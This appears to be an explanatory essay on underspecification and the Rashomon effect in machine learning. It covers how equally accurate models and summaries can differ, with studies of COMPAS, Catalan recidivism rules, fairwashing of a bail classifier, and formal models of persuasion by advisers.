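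D'Amour and colleagues generated their data with the SIR model itself, so their model had exactly the right form and only the two parameters were unknown. Their forecasts of the peak still differed by orders of magnitude. Their fitting program started from a guess at D and adjusted both parameters until the curve matched the data. Different starting guesses led to different forecasts, so whoever set the guess was choosing the forecast, probably without noticing. More accurate counts of infected people from the same weeks would not have helped. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus, which help to estimate D, and surveys of how often people meet, which help to estimate β.

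### Fifty image classifiers and a thousand genetic scores

An image classifier has millions of parameters, and nobody can list all the combinations of them that fit the training data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues sampled some of these combinations by training the same network 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. The 50 classifiers averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

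A typical pair of classifiers gave different answers for 16 per cent of even the ordinary photographs, although their overall scores were almost the same. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions, a typical pair disagreed about half the time. The researchers repeated the experiment with a larger model that had first learned from about 300 million other images. It was right far more often, but its accuracy on low-contrast images still varied about twenty times as much as its accuracy on ordinary ones.

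A stress test can pixelate every test image, or it can split the test data into groups. Ten classifiers of skin conditions, which again differed only in their seeds, varied more in accuracy on one skin type than chance would easily explain, though the researchers call that result exploratory. A more precise method changes a single detail of one input, as with the invented loan application in the bank example. The team used this method on language models that rate how similar two sentences are. They checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. On the ordinary test, every model's ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The ordinary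 test could not show which models had picked up the stereotypes much more strongly than others.

The genetic example is closer to an explanation a person might read. D'Amour and colleagues predicted people's eye pressure from their genetic variants, using simple weighted sums. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so many variants carry almost the same information, and geneticists group them into clusters and keep one from each. The researchers built 1,000 scores that kept different variants, and all did about equally well on British test data. Their performance varied much more on people outside that group. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The usual rule for choosing a variant from each cluster did no better on the new population than choosing at random.

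A variant in one of these scores often only lies near a cause of eye pressure, and 999 other lists of variants would have fitted about as well. A reader could still mistake any one score for a list of the causes.

### The Rashomon set and what its members rely on

The statistician Leo Breiman gave this problem its name. An analyst who wants an equation that uses five of 30 variables has about 140,000 ways to choose them. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, observes that many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1 per cent of the lowest. He illustrates this with three equations that use 14 different variables between them. The only variable that appears twice has a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. The same happens with other methods. Breiman once trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data and found 32 distinct solutions with about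 the same error.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the observation into a definition. Take a family of models F, a measure of error L, a reference model f_ref and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set is

R(ε) = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f_ref) + ε

where L is the average error over the population. The analyst chooses all four ingredients, so a claim that few models fit well means little without them.

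Fisher and colleagues then measure how much a model depends on a variable by scrambling it. They give each person the value that belongs to somebody else, which destroys the variable's connection with the outcome but keeps its overall distribution. The *model reliance* is the ratio

error with the variable scrambled ÷ ordinary error

If a model's error rises from 4 to 6, its reliance is 1.5. A reliance of 1 means the model does equally well without the information. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among models in the Rashomon set.

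This measure shows how different equally good models can be. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared several types of model that predicted loan defaults from the credit records of FICO, the American credit-scoring company. The last three columns of the table give the models' reliance on an outside risk score, the number of recent credit enquiries, and the share of available credit the borrower was using.

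| Model | Accuracy | Risk score | Enquiries | Credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

A bank could use any of these models without losing much accuracy, but how a borrower could improve her chances would depend on which one it used. Paying down a credit card has a large effect on her score in the logistic regression and none in the additive model.

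### How much COMPAS relies on race

Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its developer keeps the formula secret. Race is not an explicit input, but critics suspect that other inputs stand in for it. The researchers had the COMPAS scores and some of the records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They looked for models that predicted the COMPAS score rather than later crimes, and allowed an error up to about 10 per cent above that of their reference model.

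Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, the number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony, as a group, ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Because the second group includes age, its range is not for criminal history alone.

A lawyer defending COMPAS could therefore present an accurate summary that makes no use of race or sex. An opposing lawyer could present one whose error rises by 56 per cent without them. If each lawyer showed only one summary, a judge could not know that the other existed. The range also limits what either side can claim, because no model in the set relied more on race and sex than on the other group. Sampling error weakens this conclusion slightly, because the 95 per cent confidence limits extend the range for race and sex up to 1.73 and the range for the other group down to 1.62, so the two overlap.

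The ranges apply to COMPAS only if the researchers' family of models includes an accurate one that relies on each group of variables as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check. COMPAS could also be biased even if it relied little on race. Where police arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour, the number of prior offences partly reflects race, but the researchers' method treats it as a legitimate variable.

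### Seventy-eight rules for one prison system

The disagreements so far have been about reasons or unfamiliar inputs, but for people in prison it matters first whether equally good models give them different scores. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, examined this with records from Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. They developed their own scoring rules from 17,542 releases. Each rule gives whole-number points to features such as education and age at first offense, and predicts a return to prison if the total passes a threshold.

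Singh and Castillo collected 78 rules that had a training error within one percentage point of the best they had found and were similar in how evenly their errors were spread across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The points given to individual features varied widely between rules. But when the rules were tested on people released in 2019, two rules picked at random agreed on 91 per cent of the people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent.

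Agreement could have been much lower. In a large pool of rules that each misclassify 30 per cent of people, pairs need to agree only 58 per cent of the time on average. In Catalonia the rules mostly made mistakes about the same people, and they disagreed mainly about people whose totals were close to the threshold. Earlier studies of COMPAS data often found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have increased agreement, since every rule had to treat groups similarly and no rule could lower someone's risk for a worse record.

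They describe the remaining disagreement as limited. That is a fair description of the average, but about three people in ten would have received the opposite prediction from at least one of the 78 rules. The true share may be higher, because the computer search ran out of time before it found every near-best rule.

Their remedy is to give each person the lowest score that any of the rules produces, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with the single rules that the search started from, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43 to 28 per cent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 per cent. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile is a political decision. The policy does at least settle in advance that the choice among rules favours the inmate, so prison staff can't pick a harsher rule for a particular person.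 It helps less with explanations, because two inmates' scores may be explained by different rules with different points.

Models can also make the same prediction for different reasons. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel trained 200 small neural networks on artificial data, changing only the random seed, and kept the best 3 per cent, which were between 93.3 and 93.6 per cent accurate. For some inputs, these networks made the same prediction with high confidence, but their explanations differed on which changes to the input would raise or lower it. With such networks, an applicant could be told that a feature had helped her or that it had counted against her, depending on which network was used. The paper also reports contradictory explanations on real insurance and credit data, and in linear models it traces the problem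 partly to correlated features. If income and savings rise together, a model can put more weight on one and less on the other with little effect on its predictions, and a small weight can easily change sign.

### Many models of the data, or many summaries of one model

The Catalan rules are different models of one dataset. Each rule adds up its own points, so correct explanations of two rules will differ. The choice of rule is arbitrary. But COMPAS is a single existing model, so two summaries that give race different roles in it can't both be right about how it works, even if they predict its scores equally well.

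Choosing between models of an epidemic requires learning something new about the disease, but people choosing between summaries of an existing model can run it on inputs where the summaries predict different outputs. For example, they could change a defendant's postcode, leave everything else the same and see whether the score moves. Someone with access to COMPAS could do this in an afternoon. Outsiders have to fit summaries to the public scores, and the results depend on the form of summary they pick. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a regression to COMPAS scores and concluded that Black defendants received higher ones after allowing for criminal history and sex. Critics replied that the regression assumed a straight-line effect of age, which COMPAS does not appear to have. Access makes such disputes easier to settle but doesn't always end them, because several different circuits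 inside one neural network can each account for the same behaviour.

An example in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) shows how easy it is to confuse the two situations. Li generated 10,000 imaginary credit scores from a known formula with four features, trained five kinds of model on them, and measured each feature's importance with SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features. In the formula, the share of credit in use matters slightly more than the number of late payments (25 points against 24). For one of the neural networks, SHAP reversed the order (22.6 against 25.4).

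Li counts an explanation as faithful if it matches the true relationships in the data, and by that standard the second ranking is wrong. But the network may have learned to give late payments more weight, in which case the ranking describes the network correctly and credit scores incorrectly. A bank that uses the network to refuse loans owes its applicants an explanation of the network, while a researcher who wants to know what causes default needs an explanation of the true relationships in the data.

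### How much choice a short summary leaves

Suppose an existing model has 30 features and a reader can take in four. There are 27,405 ways to choose four features from 30. If 1 per cent of the resulting summaries are almost as faithful as the best one, the explainer has 274 to choose from. The explainer might pick the one that readers find most reassuring, and anyone who checked its fidelity would find nothing wrong.

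A tighter budget leaves fewer combinations of features, but more than 1 per cent of them may be near-best. With two features there are only 435 combinations, and 1 per cent of those is about four. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, calls the near-best share the Rashomon ratio and reports that it tends to be larger in simpler families of models. Breiman noticed a related effect when statisticians delete less important variables. If they cut 15 variables to four, a slight change in the data will often produce a different four and a different conclusion about what matters.

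An explainer has the most freedom to choose a summary when a model depends about equally on many features and the reader has room for only some of them. If a model adds up ten similar, unrelated features with equal weights, all summaries of a given length are equally good. There are ten summaries with one feature, 252 with five and only one with all ten. Shortening the summary from ten features to five therefore gives the explainer more choice, but shortening it further gives less. If a model uses only one feature, no other one-feature summary is as good as the one that includes it.

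How much the summaries differ also matters more than how many there are. Two summaries that each include 25 of 30 features must share at least 20, but two that each include four features picked at random share none 55 per cent of the time. Near-best summaries will overlap more than random ones if a few features dominate the model. Otherwise, an explainer limited to a few features can give two readers summaries that both fit but have no features in common.

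### Models that need no summary

Rudin and colleagues are more hopeful, concluding that large Rashomon sets often contain a model simple enough to read. The bank could then use that model instead of summarising a more complex one.

Their argument assumes that every complex model has a simple one that behaves similarly, as a deep decision tree often has a shallower one. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain many clearly different complex models, it also contains a similar simple model for each. The FICO records support this. FICO released them for a competition to explain black-box models, whose organisers believed that no simple model would be accurate. Rudin and colleagues report a decision tree with seven end points that is right about 72 per cent of the time, the same as an eight-layer neural network.

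They attribute this mainly to noise. Whether someone repays a loan or reoffends depends partly on events that no record contains. A complex model trained on such outcomes also learns random patterns in its training data, so it does worse on new cases. Analysts respond by using simpler models, and among simple models a larger share perform almost as well as the best one.

Breiman had drawn the opposite conclusion, that simplicity and accuracy conflict. He compared single decision trees with forests, which let many trees vote. His results fit Rudin's account better than his conclusion suggests. The forest cut the error from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent in recognising printed letters, where the right answer is rarely in doubt, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent in predicting diabetes. His tree-building method was also much weaker than current ones. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect,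 and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that analysts can now have both simplicity and accuracy.

The evidence for this is good for noisy data in tables, such as credit, criminal and many medical records. But Rudin and colleagues make exceptions for some medical imaging and for tasks where nobody has a practical way to build a readable model. They also point out that the Rashomon set can be very small when a complicated rule determines every answer without noise. Chess and mathematics are like this, since a position is won, drawn or lost and a proof is valid or not. Nobody has shown that simple models can match the best systems in either field.

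The same reasoning explains why it is harder to summarize an existing model accurately than to build a simple model of the world. A fixed model gives a definite output for every input, however noisy its training data were. A simple model can predict defaults as well as a complex one because both are wrong about the same unpredictable borrowers. But a summary of the complex model has to reproduce that model's mistakes as well. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a real trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in explanations of an existing model.

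Even with simple models, someone still has to choose which explanation to give. On the COMPAS data, researchers have listed the 1,365 best small decision trees and built software for browsing them. Any of these trees can truthfully explain its own decisions, because the tree is the whole model. But whoever picks the tree decides which truthful explanation defendants will hear, and might prefer one that does not mention age. People also make many mistakes with small trees when they have to remember them, as the experiments in the previous section showed.

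### Reporting a range

An analyst who can't justify choosing one model from the Rashomon set can report what its members share and where they differ. Model class reliance does this for the importance of a variable. Researchers can do the same for predictions by reporting the lowest and highest risk that any good model assigns to a person. A defendant whose risk ranges from 20 to 25 per cent is in a very different position from one whose risk ranges from 5 to 60, even if the court's model gives both 22 per cent.

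Finding the whole set takes a lot of computing, and nobody can do it exactly for neural networks. In *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, Li, Deng and Barnard instead look for a small sample of near-best models that differ as much as possible in how they use the features. In their experiments, this gave ranges at least as wide as those from exhaustive listing, with up to about 100 times fewer models. A sample can show that good models disagree, but it can't prove that they all agree, because it may miss an unusual one.

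How to narrow a wide range depends on its cause. Parikh distinguishes ties that come from small or noisy samples, which more data of the same kind will break, from ties that no amount of such data will break. If two variables always occur together, as living on the estate and having moved recently did in the bank's records, the tie will remain until someone finds or creates a case that has one without the other. Other ties come from the analyst's procedure, such as stopping a search early or insisting on a simple form.

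Li gives a further reason to keep more than one summary. Suppose a summary does as well as the model overall, but its error rate for one group of people is 30 percentage points higher than the model's. If the population changes so that an extra 20 per cent of cases come from that group, the summary will do worse than the model by at least 0.2 × 30 = 6 points, minus any small difference that existed before. Keeping several summaries with different weaknesses offers some protection. Li's method merges its explanations into one, which may improve predictions but hides disagreement that the reader could have taken as a warning.

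A range also has drawbacks. It gives the reader two numbers to remember for each feature instead of one, and it is a poor answer to someone who asks why the bank refused her, because her refusal came from one particular model. The analyst can also narrow the range by choosing a stricter tolerance, so a company that wanted to show that race hardly matters could tighten the tolerance until it excluded the models that rely heavily on race. Fisher and colleagues reduced this risk by using one part of the data to fix their family of models and their tolerance, and another to calculate the ranges.

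The range is also only as reliable as the method used to measure each model. A company can replace its model with another from the Rashomon set that makes identical predictions but leads an explanation method to give a false account, such as one that hides the use of race or another protected characteristic. Some common checks rate that false account highly. AXE, a recent test for explanations that rank features by importance, doesn't require a known correct explanation, and it detected every such substitution in its developers' experiments. Those experiments don't show whether AXE would catch a company that knew about the test and searched for a model that passes it.

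## Three accurate summaries of one bail classifier

People can accept or reject a model depending on which of several equally accurate summaries they see. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed law students different summaries of a model for bail decisions. Most students who saw one accurate summary would have used the model, while nearly all who saw another rejected it.

### What the students saw

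After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law allows release only if the judge believes the defendant will neither flee nor commit another crime. Lakkaraju and Bastani had records of about 32,000 defendants whom state courts released between 1990 and 2009, with 37 features for each. They first asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which features a model should use or ignore. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to use past time in jail and past failures to appear in court.

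The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. Its predictions were right for 83 per cent of the defendants held back for testing. The classifier was itself a short set of if-then rules, so people could read it directly. One rule rated any Black man who paid no rent as risky.

The three summaries had the same format but included different features. One rated defendants as risky if they faced a misdemeanour charge, had more than one past arrest and had been in jail.

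Forty-one of the students took part in the main study. Each saw either the classifier or one summary, chosen at random, along with a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The researchers asked the students whether they would "trust the underlying model enough to deploy it", and why.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
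| Summary with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary with jail and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

The reasons students gave mostly concerned whether they had seen race and gender in the rules. Despite the warning about correlations, most students who saw neither feature approved a model that used both.

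### Why fidelity did not expose the difference

A summary can leave out race and gender and still predict what the classifier will do, because other features in the records carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even a summary with perfect fidelity can mislead. In their example, as in the bank's letter, two features always match and the summary names the wrong one.

They also prove a limit on how much fidelity an explainer has to give up when the two features are not identical. Let e be the error of the best short summary that may use any feature. Let r be the error of the best model, however long, that imitates the classifier without the objectionable features. Let a be the extra error from also keeping those features out of a short summary of that imitation. Then some short summary without them has an error of at most

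e + 2r + a

The term r appears twice because the proof goes from the classifier to its imitation and back, and each step can add an error of r. If e is 1 per cent, r is 0.5 per cent and a is 0.2 per cent, an innocent-looking summary with a fidelity of at least 97.8 per cent must exist. The better the remaining features stand in for race, the smaller r is and the less fidelity the explainer loses by leaving race out.

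The test set contained about 8,000 defendants, so the most trusted summary, with a fidelity of 98.2 per cent, disagreed with the classifier about roughly 140 of them. The summary that included race disagreed about roughly 90. A reader who saw both figures would have had a weak reason to prefer the one with race, but each student saw only one summary. A stress test that changed only a defendant's race would have separated the summaries much more clearly, because the classifier's prediction sometimes changes with race, while the prediction from a summary without race stays the same. Court records contain no pairs of defendants who differ only in race, so a fidelity score calculated from them doesn't measure this difference.

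A court that used the most trusted summary in place of the classifier would have treated 98.2 per cent of defendants identically. If Black defendants made up 40 per cent of the records, the summary and the classifier could differ by at most 4.5 percentage points in the share of Black defendants they rated risky. Taking race out of the rules would therefore have left most of any large racial gap in place, which the students may have missed. The summary wrongly implied that the classifier ignored race, but anyone who ran it on the records could still have estimated how differently the classifier treated Black and white defendants. Even that check can fail. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that, on four datasets, high-fidelity summaries could look much fairer than the models they described.

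### How much 41 students can show

Each group probably had about ten students, since 9.1 per cent is one in eleven and 88 per cent is probably eight in nine. With groups of that size, chance alone would produce such a wide gap only about once in a thousand experiments, so luck is a poor explanation for the main result. The size of the effect is much less certain. If eight out of nine students trust a model, the true share among similar students could be anywhere from 52 per cent to nearly 100. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest that including the features students wanted raised trust from 70 to 88 per cent, but that difference amounts to one or two people.

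Every student saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the innocent-looking summaries created trust or just gave students no reason to withhold it. The students had earlier told the researchers which features a model should ignore, which may have made them look for race and gender. They also answered only one yes-or-no question and weren't deciding about a real defendant. Because the researchers built the classifier to be objectionable, the study shows that accurate summaries can mislead informed readers, but not how often summaries of models used in real courts do.

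Later experiments used different models and explanations. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people a model that predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7 per cent of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would be right 94.8 per cent of the time. Participants judged eight candidates with the model's prediction in view. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates.

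All of this information was true, but giving people more of it did not help them judge whether the model was fair. People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other two groups. They also reported more trust than those who saw the least. Nobody worked out the complete rule, although it used only two features. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. But the groups' ratings of the model for gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly, so the extra information affected reliance more clearly than opinions about fairness.

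The effect was smaller in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), a study with 818 participants. They read explanations of a loan model that approved 24 per cent of men and 1.4 per cent of women. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, mainly because they noticed the bias. One experiment changed only the presentation. One version was as plain as possible, and the other had extra graphs that appeared when readers pointed at a feature. Readers of the fuller version saw less bias and trusted the model more, though they understood it about equally well. The effect on trust was 0.2 standard deviations, so the average reader of the fuller version trusted the model more than about 58 per cent of the other group. Each version had only about 75 readers, which is usually too few to detect an effect this small. The analysis presumably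 counted each person's repeated answers separately, which would overstate the certainty.

Changing the layout therefore seems to matter far less than removing the one feature readers object to. This is plausible, since the law students who saw race in the rules could say no for that reason alone.

### Letting readers ask their own questions

Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the six remaining students a tool that produced summaries on request. A student could ask how the classifier treated defendants of different races, and the tool would return separate rules for each race. Only one of the six trusted the classifier.

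One in six is close to the 9.1 per cent who trusted the classifier after reading its actual rules, but six people are too few to show much. The true share could be anywhere from under 1 to 64 per cent. Even if half of all such students would trust the classifier after using the tool, about 11 per cent of groups of six would include one or none who did. The researchers also did not randomly assign students to the tool or to a fixed summary, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

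These students already suspected race and gender, an advantage many readers lack. An applicant whom the bank refused because of her housing estate would have to think of the estate before she could ask about it. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Nguyen and Baumler, 2023) found that explanations helped people notice when a model used a protected feature directly, but not when it used a proxy for one. Telling people about the correlation between the two features helped them recognise the unfairness.

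Conversation can also make people too confident. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025), people who could discuss a model's explanations with a chatbot understood the model better and trusted it more than people with a fixed display. Both groups relied on the model too much, and a more capable chatbot built on a large language model increased that overreliance. The researchers suspect that both groups overestimated how well they understood the model.

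Settling which question the explanation has to answer probably helps more. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations with statistics such as averages, which condense something complicated into a few numbers and are easy to misread. They recommend designing each explanation to answer a specific question. None of the three bail summaries could answer, for example, whether a given prediction would change if the defendant were white and everything else stayed the same.

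### When the explainer and the reader want different things

Whoever runs a tool that answers questions can make its answers misleading. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish situations where everyone wants the same thing, such as engineers fixing their own model, from situations where interests conflict. An applicant who is refused a loan may use the bank's explanation to challenge the refusal, so the bank has an incentive to choose an explanation that makes this difficult.

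The bank can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the model itself and the group of people with whom the method compares the applicant. For every applicant in a standard set of German credit records, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different answers to what would have changed the decision. On a set of cancer records, the explanations of a classifier that was 96 per cent accurate looked much like those of a classifier trained on random labels.

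They also argue that when interests conflict, an outsider can't verify an explanation without running the model on inputs of their own choice. An outsider who can do that doesn't need the explanation, because they could test the decisions for discrimination directly.

This seems right for the bail classifier. An inspector would learn more by changing each defendant's race than by reading all three summaries. But Bordt and colleagues go too far when they claim that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. There may be no unique answer to which feature mattered most, but whether a model's output depends on race is a matter of fact. Their paper covers explanations of single decisions and the bail summaries covered a whole model, but the argument about inspection applies to both.

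Without an inspector, applicants could pool the decisions and explanations they received and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proves that this may take an enormous number of cases when the model uses many features.

One reply, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025), argues that in medicine, where interests are shared, an approximate explanation can be useful even if it does not reproduce the model's reasoning. It cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the AI also highlighted regions of the chest X-rays than when it gave no explanation. This is compatible with Bordt and colleagues' view, since they too regard medical diagnosis as largely cooperative.

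Another reply is that explanations become more useful if the reader knows the model is simple. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an informative explanation as one that rules out some pattern of predictions the reader would otherwise have thought possible. Several popular methods rule out nothing when the model may be arbitrarily complex, but they become informative for decision trees of limited depth or functions that change slowly. A bank could therefore make its explanations more useful by guaranteeing a limit on its model's complexity, if someone outside the bank could check the guarantee.

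Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, advise people who want to overturn a decision to look for evidence other than explanations. An explanation that conflicts with common sense shows at most that the model is wrong about somebody similar. An applicant has a stronger case if the bank's data about her are wrong, if the decision ignored a fact that would reverse it, or if equally good models (a Rashomon set) disagree about her, as they often do.

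The most technical reply tries to remove some of the explainer's choices. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a bank first publishes a code that commits it to one model without revealing the model. With each decision, it sends the applicant a cryptographic proof that it calculated both the decision and the explanation from that model by the agreed method. For small neural networks and a standard explanation method, producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

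Commitment would also help with human decisions. A university could select students by a hidden process and then invent an innocent-looking rule that gives the same results, perhaps one based on the first letter of each surname. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) discusses requiring the university to announce its procedure before it admits anyone. But a commitment only prevents later changes. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could train a model from the start to make biased predictions and produce harmless-looking explanations, and its proofs would all be valid.

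## An adviser who picks the story after seeing the data

A bank that has committed to one model can't change it to suit a particular applicant. Most advisers make no such commitment. They look at a record that everyone can see and then decide how to explain it. They can mislead a reader without hiding or falsifying anything, because the reader has all the data and lacks only an interpretation.

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam 2019, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021) gives a formal theory of an adviser who picks the story after seeing the data. One of its examples is the stock analysts of the late 1990s, who justified the prices of internet companies by counting page views when the usual financial measures looked poor.

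### When a reader adopts a story

In the theory, a reader starts with a default story about the data and hears another one from an adviser. The reader adopts the adviser's story if it makes the data at least as probable as the default does:

Pr(h | m, μ₀) ≥ Pr(h | d, μ₀)

Here h is the history that both of them have seen, m is the adviser's story and d is the default. The reader wants to know some fact ω, such as a fund's true chance of a good year, and μ₀ is what the reader believed about ω before seeing the history. Each side of the condition is an average over the possible values of ω:

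Pr(h | m, μ₀) = ∫ π_m(h | ω) dμ₀(ω)

The term π_m(h | ω) is the probability of the history if the story m is right and the fact is ω. The integral gives more weight to values of ω that the reader thought likely. After choosing a story, the reader updates their belief about ω by Bayes' rule and acts on the result.

This reader never invents a story, and doesn't account for the adviser's interests or for the adviser having seen the data first. The first assumption has some plausibility, since people who can't write jokes can still tell which ones are funny. Similarly, *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) shows mathematically that finding a persuasive message in public information is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, but that checking a message someone else has found is easy.

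### Ten years of a fund

Suppose a fund's record over ten years is W L L W L W L L W W, where W is a year in which it beat the market and L a year in which it didn't. Before seeing the record, the reader considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the rate θ stayed the same throughout, the probability of this exact record is

∫₀¹ θ⁵(1 − θ)⁵ dθ = 1/2,772

With this prior, the chance of success next year is the number of wins plus one, divided by the number of years plus two. Five wins in ten years give 6/12, or 50 per cent.

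An adviser who sells the fund says that it changed after year eight, perhaps because a new manager arrived. The first eight years and the last two then have separate success rates, and the probability of the record becomes 1/504 × 1/3 = 1/1,512, which is 1.83 times as high as before. The forecast now depends only on the last two years, so it rises to 3/4. By the rule above, the reader adopts this story and its forecast.

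The adviser could have placed the change after any of the first nine years.

| Change after year | Fit, compared with no change | Chance of success next year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 57% |
| 6 | 0.66 | 50% |
| 7 | 0.83 | 60% |
| 8 | 1.83 | 75% |
| 9 | 1.10 | 67% |

A change after year one fits the data exactly as well as a change after year nine, and both fit better than no change. Someone selling a rival fund could use the first to forecast 45 per cent, while the fund's own adviser could use the second to forecast 67 per cent.

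### Charging for the choice

A reader who knows that the adviser had nine break points to choose from can correct for it. Suppose the reader initially thinks a change is as likely as no change, and equally likely at each of the nine points. The story about year eight then starts with one-ninth of the weight of the constant rate. Its advantage of 1.83 shrinks to 1.83/9, or about 0.2, so the constant rate is about five times as probable as a change in that year. The nine stories of change together are 0.95 times as probable as the constant rate, so the record gives no reason to think anything changed. If the reader averages the forecasts of all ten stories, weighted by their updated probabilities, the chance of success next year is 54 per cent.

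The same correction can be made in bits, as in compression theory. Naming one of nine break points takes 3.2 bits, but the better fit saves only 0.9 bits.

To make this correction, the reader has to know how many stories the adviser could have told. An adviser who could also choose the starting year and the index that counts as "the market" had far more than nine to choose from. Schwartzstein and Sunderam leave the correction out of their theory because, as they point out, even social scientists often fail to make it for their own results.

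New data is a better test, because the adviser couldn't have fitted the story to it. For his business book *Good to Great* (2001), Jim Collins picked 11 companies whose shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years and looked for what they had in common. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compared the story that these companies changed at the start of that period with the assumption that their average return stayed constant. Over 30 years, the companies' returns were eight times as probable under the story of a change. Schwartzstein and Sunderam then added almost 20 later years, in which the companies did slightly worse than the market, and the full set of returns was 25 per cent less probable under the story of a change than under a constant average return. The book was still among the five bestselling business books in 2016–2017.

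Asking the adviser to choose a story before the data arrive also helps, but only if the adviser must choose just one. Aina's *Tailored Stories* analyses advisers who offer several interpretations in advance. Suppose a reader thinks a fund is equally likely to be good or bad. The adviser says that good funds always rise and bad ones rise half the time. The adviser also offers a second theory, in which good funds always fall at first, while they buy cheap shares, and bad ones fall half the time. If the fund rises, the reader adopts the first theory because it fits better (a rise had a 75 per cent chance under the first theory and 25 per cent under the second), and becomes two-thirds confident that the fund is good. If the fund falls, the second theory fits better by the same margin, and the reader again becomes two-thirds confident. The reader grows more optimistic either way, which could not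 happen to someone who updated their beliefs consistently.

### What limits the adviser

A story that fits well can't move the reader far. By Bayes' rule, the reader's new belief in ω is π_m(h | ω) × μ₀(ω) / Pr(h | m, μ₀). The first term is a probability, so it is at most 1, and the reader only adopts stories that fit at least as well as the default. Therefore

new belief in ω ≤ μ₀(ω) / Pr(h | d, μ₀)

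If the reader is willing to consider any story at all, the adviser can produce every belief within this limit.

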